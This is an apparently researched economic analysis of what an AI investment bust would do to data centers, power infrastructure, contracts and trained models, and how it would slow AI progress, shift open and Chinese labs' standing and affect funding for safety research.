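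Old industrial buildings can have a negative value. None of the aerospace manufacturers that Ramey and Shapiro studied had sold its buildings by the time of the study. Owners of such plants often found that removing asbestos and meeting other environmental rules would cost more than a buyer would pay, so they demolished the buildings. New data centers should be easier to sell.

For a half-built site, the money already spent matters less than the cost of finishing. The buildings and power equipment of the 200 MW campus cost $2.6 billion. Suppose they would sell for only $1.5 billion in a bust. If the developer has already spent $1.6 billion, a buyer could pay up to $500 million for the unfinished site, spend another $1 billion and break even. If the developer has spent only $600 million, finishing would cost $2 billion, so nobody would do it. The developer would sell the land and any transformers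 it had bought, and abandon the foundations.

### Who pays for unused power lines and generators?

A data center company often doesn't own the power lines and plants that serve it. American utilities normally build them and recover the cost, plus a profit, through electricity rates that state regulators approve. If a project is canceled and its developer has not promised to cover the cost, other customers may have to pay, unless regulators make the utility's shareholders take the loss.

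For example, the power infrastructure for the 200 MW campus costs $400 million. Spread over 30 years at 7 percent, that is about $32 million a year. If the campus never opened and a million households had to cover the cost instead, each would pay about $32 a year. The charge for one project would hardly be noticeable on a bill, but a utility might be building for dozens of campuses.

Regulators have started to require longer commitments. In July 2025 Ohio approved rules for the utility AEP Ohio under which large new data centers must pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. This is a sensible protection, but it doesn't last as long as the utility's equipment. If a utility depreciated $400 million of equipment evenly over 30 years, it would still have $240 million to recover after 12. A promise from an SPV with no other assets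 is also worth little in a bankruptcy, unless the utility has a deposit or a guarantee from a stronger company.

Power plants raise the same problem on a larger scale. In August 2025 Louisiana regulators let the utility Entergy build three gas plants, mainly to serve Meta's Hyperion campus, at a cost of about $3.2 billion. Meta agreed to a 15-year contract, but gas plants usually last 30 years or more. If Meta left after 15 years, other customers could have to pay about half the original cost. Those customers might need the plants by then anyway, to replace older ones or supply new factories.

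A gas plant connected to the grid is unlikely to be stranded, because it can run whenever electricity sells for more than the cost of the fuel. If a megawatt-hour sells for $50 and the fuel to generate it costs $30, the plant earns $20 toward its other costs. A surplus of such plants would also lower wholesale prices, which would return some of the money to customers.

Generators that supply only one data center are riskier. If the site closes, the owner has to connect them to the grid or move them, and while small turbines can be moved, a large plant can't. A long power line to a remote campus is the most likely to be stranded, since there may be no other customers nearby.

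### Contracts and trained models

A contract can be worth more than the chip it covers. Suppose a customer has agreed to pay $5 an hour for three more years, and the market rent falls to $2. The extra $3 an hour adds up to about $79,000, more than the chip's original cost of $67,000. Buyers of a bankrupt cloud company would therefore want its contracts with reliable customers at least as much as its equipment. But a ten-year contract offers little protection, Hepp points out, if the customer can cancel it after 90 days.

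Contracts to buy chips or electricity become a burden when prices fall. A bankrupt American company can generally reject them, leaving the supplier to claim damages as an unsecured creditor. A solvent hyperscaler has to pay or negotiate. Chipmakers and power companies would therefore lose most on orders from the weakest customers, who may also have paid the smallest deposits.

A trained model costs almost nothing to store, and its owner can copy it to any suitable data center. But it loses value even faster than a chip, because customers leave when a rival releases something better or cheaper. The free Chinese model released in July shows how quickly a lab can lose its lead. In Kermani and Ma's data, business service companies expected to recover only 6 percent of the book value of intangible assets such as software, licenses and goodwill. That figure is only a rough guide for models, because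 companies often record training costs as an expense instead of an asset.

A failed lab's model would be worth most to a buyer that also got its customers and researchers. The researchers could quit, so a hyperscaler might hire them without buying the model. If nobody wanted to keep selling the model, the lab's creditors could still license it cheaply to several companies at once, which they could not do with a chip.

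### Likely outcomes

The outcomes below assume a bust in which rents fall by more than half and several neoclouds go bankrupt, but most people who use AI keep using it.

| Asset | Can it cover its running costs? | Who else could use it? | How fast does it age? | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent AI chips and servers | Yes, unless rents fall by more than 90% | Other AI and cloud companies | About five years | Sold cheaply, usually with the site, and kept running |
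| Older AI chips | Usually | Customers with simpler work | Little useful life left | Kept while rents cover power, then scrapped for parts |
| Finished buildings and cooling | Yes, with a tenant | Mostly other AI companies | Decades for the building, less for cooling | Sold or leased at lower rents; remote sites may stand empty |
| Grid connections | Cheap to keep | Data centers, factories and miners | Decades | Reused |
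| Power plants | Yes, when electricity prices exceed fuel costs | Anyone on the same grid | 30 years or more | Kept running; other customers may pay part of the cost |
| Power lines to remote sites | Only if someone uses them | Few others | Decades | Stranded if no new user comes |
| Half-built sites | No income yet | Other developers | Slowly, if protected from the weather | Finished if nearly complete, otherwise abandoned or sold as land |
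| Customers' contracts | Yes, if the customer can pay | Any company able to provide the service | Until they expire | Sold with the data center or renegotiated |
| Orders for chips and power | No, if prices have fallen | Buyers who still need them | Quickly for chips | Canceled by bankrupt companies, paid or renegotiated by others |
| Trained models | Yes, while customers stay | Other labs and cloud companies | Months to a few years | Sold with the lab's business, licensed cheaply or retired |

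## What would a bust do to the pace of AI progress?

AI would keep improving after a bust, but more slowly, because most of the chips would keep running. How much progress slowed would depend on how long the slump lasted and whether researchers can keep finding better methods without many more chips each year. On the estimates below, a one-year pause in financing would delay progress by about five to eight months. A slump of several years could delay the most advanced systems by one year to more than four.

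### More chips every year, even in a bust

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold computing power equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, three times as much as a year earlier. So they sold the equivalent of about 13 million H100s during 2025. Quarterly sales of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

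At that pace they would add 33 million in 2026, for a total of about 53 million. The table shows what would happen in 2027 at different levels of spending. Its figures are based on a dollar buying 30 percent more computing power each year, and they don't subtract old chips that owners retire.

| Spending on AI chips in 2027 | Added in 2027 | Total at the end of 2027 | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
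| Boom continues | 83 million | 137 million | 2.6 times |
| Same as in 2026 | 43 million | 97 million | 1.8 times |
| 30% lower | 30 million | 84 million | 1.6 times |
| 60% lower | 17 million | 71 million | 1.3 times |

Even if spending fell by 60 percent, the world would have a third more AI computing power at the end of the year than at the start. Nearly 90 percent of the chips in use at the end of 2026 would be less than two years old, so few would need replacing before about 2030. After that, a continuing slump would do more damage, because the chips from the boom years would wear out at about the same time.

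The leading labs' computing power could grow faster than the world's total for a while if they took a larger share of it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20 percent of the AI chips in operation, and the five largest labs together probably used less than half. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and other kinds of AI. If the world's total grew 1.3-fold and OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share rose from 20 to 30 percent, their computing power would almost double.

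Even without a bust, the top AI labs' computing power can't keep growing at its recent pace for much longer. OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year through 2025. Epoch AI calculates that once the top labs use most of the world's AI chips, keeping up that pace would require capital spending to more than double every year, starting from about $1 trillion. That would be possible only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster. Some of any slowdown blamed on a bust would therefore have happened anyway.

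### Experiments use more chips than finished models

A lab needs chips to train the models it releases, to run experiments and to serve customers. Denain and Wu found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about 10 percent going to the final training runs for released models. The share was 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese labs. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models the companies never released.

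Anthropic spends more on computing for research than for serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that it spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025. In the first half of 2026, its computing bill was $8.9 billion, and less than a third of that went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

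In a bust, a lab short of cash would probably protect the work that customers pay for. Suppose it has 100 units of computing power and uses 65 for research, 30 for customers and 5 for everything else. If the total stayed at 100 while customers' use doubled, research would drop to 35 units, and progress could slow sharply even though the lab had kept all its chips.

More efficient equipment and software would ease this squeeze. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could do nearly 80 percent more agent work.

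The lab could also protect its next model by taking computing away from experiments. If final training runs use 10 percent of research computing, doubling that share would leave only 11 percent less for everything else. New models might therefore keep improving at nearly the usual pace for a year or so. Progress would slow later, because labs find better training methods through experiments.

### Do better algorithms need more chips?

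Algorithmic progress means getting the same ability from less computing power, through better model designs, training methods or data. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated it at about 3.5-fold a year, so a lab could match a year-old model with less than a third of the computing power. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent range from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

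They measured AI ability by the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, developed this measure. From 2019 to 2025, the length doubled about every seven months.

In their model, task length depends on training computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need chips, and good ideas get harder to find over time. If computing power grows steadily, the model settles into this pattern:

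growth in algorithms = (λ/β) × growth in computing power for experiments

Here λ is how much running more experiments speeds up discovery, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Growth is measured on a logarithmic scale, as the rate of doubling. With λ/β at 0.95, a figure Whitfill and colleagues take from earlier research on OpenAI, fourfold growth in computing power brings algorithmic gains of about 3.7-fold. With only 1.5-fold growth, the gains would drop to about 1.5-fold. A chip shortage would therefore slow progress both by shrinking training runs and by reducing the number of experiments.

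The paper checks the link between computing power and task length by comparing large and small models from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses much the same algorithms at every size. The length of tasks the models could complete rose fairly steadily with computing power, though the gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models. This supports the first part of the theory but doesn't test whether algorithmic progress depends on experiments.

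*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives another reason to expect a slowdown. Many of the best methods, including the transformer design behind today's language models, save much more computing power in large models than in small ones. Frontier developers have become tens of thousands of times more efficient, while small developers have gained far less. If labs can't build larger models, they may be unable to benefit from such methods or even discover them.

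*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this idea:

ability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. If A is 100 and T is 10, ability is 10 × 10 = 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because there is too little computing power to use the better algorithms. Then doubling T to 20 raises ability to 400. But the same paper suggests that researchers may have developed methods for large models because they expected to have more chips. In a long slump, they would have good reason to look for methods that don't need more chips.

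Recent evidence also counts against a strict link between chips and progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that task length now doubles about every 3.6 months, roughly half the earlier doubling time. If task length depended only on growth in computing power, that growth would have had to jump from 4-fold to about 15-fold a year. It did not rise nearly that much. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

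### A slowdown in numbers

Suppose a lab's computing power had been growing 4-fold a year and its algorithms had been improving 3-fold. Together they would have made its effective computing power grow 12-fold. If a bust cuts growth in computing power to 1.5-fold, the doubling time for task length becomes:

new doubling time = 3.6 months × ln(12) / ln(1.5 × new algorithmic gain)

The best public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours, according to Kinniment and colleagues. The table shows how long it would take for models to be able to complete tasks of a work-month (167 hours) and a work-year (2,000 hours).

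| Growth in computing power | Algorithmic gain per year | Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (no bust) | 3-fold | 3.6 months | 9 months | 1.9 years |
| 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 6 months | 16 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.5-fold | 2-fold | 8 months | 21 months | 4.2 years |
| 1.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 12 months | 32 months | 6.4 years |

In the last row, algorithmic progress slows in proportion to computing power, as Whitfill and colleagues predict. Month-long tasks are then delayed by almost two years, and year-long tasks by four and a half. More distant goals are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower rate.

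AI-assisted research could shorten these delays. Algorithms would have to improve 8-fold a year instead of 3-fold to make up fully for the lost computing power.

That may be less far-fetched than it sounds, because algorithms may already be improving much faster than 3-fold a year. In the Llama and Qwen models, doubling the computing power lengthened the tasks they could complete by only about 37 percent. If that relationship still holds and computing power is growing 4-fold a year, a 3.6-month doubling time implies algorithmic gains of about 40-fold a year. If those gains continued through a bust, the doubling time would rise only to about 4.5 months. This estimate is shaky because it applies a relationship from older models to new ones trained very differently. If algorithmic gains slowed in proportion to computing power, the doubling time would be about 12 months, regardless of how large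 those gains had been.

### Months or years?

Forecasters disagree mainly about whether AI systems that do research can make up for a shortage of chips. A lab with ten times as many of these systems might find better methods much faster, or the systems might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labor can replace computing power. The two were good substitutes in their first model, but labor could hardly replace computing power in their second, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. They had limited data on computing and wages, so the question is still open.

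Whitfill, Snodin and Becker expect slower growth in computing power to delay AI progress by years. They used OpenAI's spending plans, under which that growth slows from about 2028 even without a bust, and found that AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay was seven years. Their dates are already too late because progress has since sped up, and they assume that AI won't accelerate its own development without more chips.

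There is now some evidence of that acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic had been progressing about twice as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI research by AI systems probably explains most of the difference, and saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the finding.

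*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) concludes that this doubling of speed rules out the strongest version of the bottleneck argument, but that a shortage of chips could still matter later. Even the first conclusion may not apply to a bust. Anthropic was adding computing power very quickly throughout the period, so its record doesn't show what AI researchers could do without new chips. Coding agents also need chips to run, and Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of them, valued at list prices, has been doubling roughly every month.

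A doubling time of six to eight months therefore seems more likely than 12 months, at least for a bust that starts soon. Progress recently accelerated more than it would have if it were strictly proportional to computing power, but no leading lab has yet had to sustain its pace while its computing power grew slowly. If labs fully automate AI research before a bust begins, the bust could slow progress less.

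### Why a six-week delay costs only a few days

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He put the delay at six weeks or more and said it would give the company time to improve security and alignment, according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

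The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026) adds in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the true figure is probably slightly higher. The estimate is so low because the rest of Anthropic's research would continue. If final training runs use 10 percent of research computing, six weeks of them use about as much computing as four days of all the company's research. Even that computing wouldn't be lost, because the chips could run experiments in the meantime.

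A year-long bust would set progress back by much more than the 17 to 26 days that scaling the six-week estimate to a year would give. Anthropic kept its chips and staff and postponed one training run, whereas a bust would leave labs with fewer chips for everything, including the experiments that improve later models.

The AI Futures Project has also modeled limits on research, which are closer to what a bust would do. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that if labs could use only 15 percent of their computing power to make AI more capable, an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would come about a year later. In the paper's example of a typical lab, that share starts at 64 percent, so the limit cuts it by about three-quarters. A bust would probably not cut research that deeply at every lab.

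Delays don't scale proportionally in these models either. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to study a rule that labs must wait before using each new AI system for research. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The second wait is more than four times as long but causes only 3.4 times the delay, because researchers keep using the previous system, which is nearly as good.

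### If financing stops for about a year

A short pause might hardly be noticeable at first. Lenders have already committed money for equipment on order and expect to pay out about $24 billion of the financing for Anthropic's chips by the summer of 2027, according to Epoch AI. Labs would also still have models in development when the pause began.

Suppose growth in the labs' computing power then fell to 1.5-fold for a year before returning to 4-fold. If algorithms kept improving 3-fold a year, progress would run at 61 percent of its normal speed during the slowdown, a delay of about five months. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to growth in computing power, the delay would be about eight and a half months.

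Cheap secondhand computing could reduce the loss. If rents halved, a lab with the same budget could rent twice as many chips, the same increase as six months of growth at the old pace. But most labs have long contracts at the old prices, so they would get the discount only on new capacity. A lab with plenty of cash and few commitments might come out of the pause with a larger lead.

### If the slump lasts for years

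In a longer slump, labs would run out of easy ways to compensate. They can acquire a larger share of the world's chips or use a larger share of their own for final training runs, but only up to a point. By the early 2030s they would also need to replace the chips from the boom. If chipmakers had cut research because sales were low, the replacements might not be much better.

The length of the delay depends most on assumptions about algorithms. AI would reach year-long tasks about 14 months later if algorithms keep improving 3-fold, and about four and a half years later if their progress slows in proportion to growth in computing power. Research labor would probably become scarcer too, since investors pay for researchers as well as chips. Whitfill and colleagues found that it made little difference if labs kept hiring as before. Halving growth in computing power then slowed growth in task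 length by about 45 percent instead of 50 percent.

Even so, a long slump would not stop progress. Epoch AI points out that companies can train new models with a fixed amount of computing power. People would also keep finding uses for existing models, so AI could continue to change the economy while its abilities improved slowly.

### If a leading lab fails

The failure of one lab would probably do less direct damage than either kind of slump. Amodei writes that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If the leader closed, a rival would soon reach the same point, and it could hire the leader's researchers and rent its chips.

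The table compares the five labs with the most computing power at the end of 2025. The figures for Google and Meta are rough because both companies use many of their chips for other purposes.

| Lab | H100 equivalents in use | Who owns most of the chips? | Money available in a bust |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Cloud companies | Large revenue, but heavy losses |
| Google DeepMind | Just under 2 million | Google | Alphabet's profits from other businesses |
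| Meta | Perhaps about 1 million | Meta | Advertising revenue |
| Anthropic | Over 1 million | Cloud companies | Fast-growing revenue and $93 billion from its share sale |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | SpaceX, its parent company | SpaceX's other income, including rent from rival labs |

Google looks most likely to survive with its research intact, because it has chips, customers and a profitable parent company. Meta could also keep its research going, though its shareholders might object to AI spending that brought in little money.

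Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter. At that rate, the money from its share sale would cover more than two years of computing even if it had no revenue. But if its spending kept growing fourfold a year, the same money would last about a year. The company plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing (Forlini, 2026). Whether it survived a bust would depend on how much of that spending it could postpone.

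OpenAI is more exposed. According to Epoch AI, it has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, about as much as its annualized revenue at the end of November. If investors stopped covering its losses, it would have to cut research quickly or find a buyer. A company such as Microsoft might want its models and staff, so OpenAI could disappear as an independent company while much of its research continued.

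The greater danger is that one lab's failure would frighten lenders away from the others. OpenAI and Anthropic rent from many of the same cloud companies, which might then cancel projects meant for both. In that case the whole industry would face a pause or a long slump.

### Would open models and China catch up?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would probably get closer to the frontier in a bust. The best of them was only six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October 2026, according to Epoch AI. Many of their developers have very little computing power. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined.

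Cheap chips would let these developers train larger models and use the methods that Gundlach and colleagues found work best at large scale. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that smaller developers should catch up in the long run as long as some improvements in hardware and algorithms reach everyone. Secret methods slow this catching up, but researchers who lost their jobs at a failed lab would take some of their knowledge elsewhere.

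Small developers also depend on the leaders. They learn which ideas work without paying for all the failed experiments, and some train their models on the answers of stronger ones. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose. Once open models had nearly caught up, their developers would have less to copy and would have to pay for more of their own experiments.

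The same is true of many Chinese labs. Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If the lead is nine months, and Chinese models keep doubling their task length every 3.6 months while American models slow to doubling every six, China would catch up in just under two years. It would probably take longer than that. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a slower American frontier would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

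China mainly lacks chips, and an American bust would do little to fix that while export controls remained. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest. Chinese labs also have less revenue to fall back on. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. If private investors in China also became nervous, those labs would need more help from the state or from larger technology companies. The American lead would probably shrink in a bust, but it might not disappear.

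### More time for safety research, but less money

A slower pace would give safety researchers more time to study each generation of AI before the next one arrived. But safety research rarely brings in revenue, so a lab short of money might cut it first. In Larsen and Dean's example of a typical lab, research that doesn't make AI more capable, including safety research, gets 4 percent of the computing power.

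Whether a bust helps or hurts safety research depends on how much its funding is cut. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 6 months instead of every 3.6, researchers have about 65 percent more time per doubling. With a 30 percent smaller budget, they could still do about 16 percent more work per doubling. They would do less only if their budget shrank by more than about 40 percent.

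Anthropic's six-week delay is a poor guide to what labs would do in a bust. According to a reader's comment on StanislavKrym's post, the company also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. It could afford that because investors had just given it $93 billion. A lab that slowed down for lack of money would be under pressure to move researchers from safety to capabilities, and might also release models with less testing to bring in revenue sooner.
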